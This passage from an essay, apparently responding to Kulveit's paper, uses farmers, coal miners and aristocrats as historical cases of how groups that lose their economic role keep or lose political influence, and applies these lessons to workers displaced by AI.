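Farmers are also a biased sample, because they attract attention for having kept their influence. Suppose 20 groups lost their economic role and each had an independent 10 percent chance of keeping its influence. The chance that at least one kept it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. So we should expect to find such a group even if influence rarely lasts.

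Other groups lost much more influence than farmers did. In a comment on Kulveit's paper, Matthew Barnett gives the aristocracy as his main example of a group whose influence declined because of industrial growth, and adds that people generally don't regard this as a bad thing. British coal mines employed more than a million people in 1920 and about 200,000 when the government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85. The last deep mine closed in 2015. The miners had a strong union and concentrated votes, but they didn't own the mines. Germany, by contrast, kept subsidising its hard coal mines until 2018.

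Farmers have not always kept their influence. Britain abolished its grain tariffs in the 1840s, when about a fifth of its workers farmed. Its farmers then got little protection until the early 1930s, except in the years around the First World War, even though Britain was rich and its farm population was shrinking.

Counting each country as a separate case doesn't solve the problem, because rich countries sold into the same world market and negotiated under the same trade rules. Many European ones also shared a single farm policy. In most rich countries, farm numbers, incomes, food budgets and programmes changed together, so we can't tell which of farmers' advantages were essential. Another group might have most of them but lack the one that mattered.

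### What another group would need

The farm evidence suggests that another group could keep its influence if most of these conditions held:

- Its members can vote, and elections decide who governs. South Korea began to protect its farmers under a dictator, so this may not be strictly necessary.
- Supporting the group costs other people little, because it is small or because they have become much richer.
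- The people who pay are still productive, and the government still depends on them.
- Its members own something that keeps its value when their labour doesn't, as farmers own land or milk quotas.
- It has organisations that people join for other reasons, such as insurance or banking, and that can survive when membership falls.
- Laws already protect it before its decline, because farmers found it easier to block cuts than to win new benefits.
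- Most of its members can find other work, so the number who need support keeps falling.
- The public likes the group or believes that it needs what the group produces.

If AI replaced most of a country's translators, those who lost their jobs would be few and cheap to support. They could vote, and many could look for other work. But they own no equivalent of farmland, they have no large organisation, and no existing programme guarantees the price of a translation, so they would probably get less support than farmers did.

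If AI replaced most workers in every occupation, the displaced workers would start with some advantages that farmers lacked. They would be a majority of voters, and pensions, schools and health care are much larger programmes than farm support. But they would have no other occupation to move into, and supporting them would cost far more than supporting farmers did. Whoever owned the AI would have to pay for that support, rather than millions of other workers.
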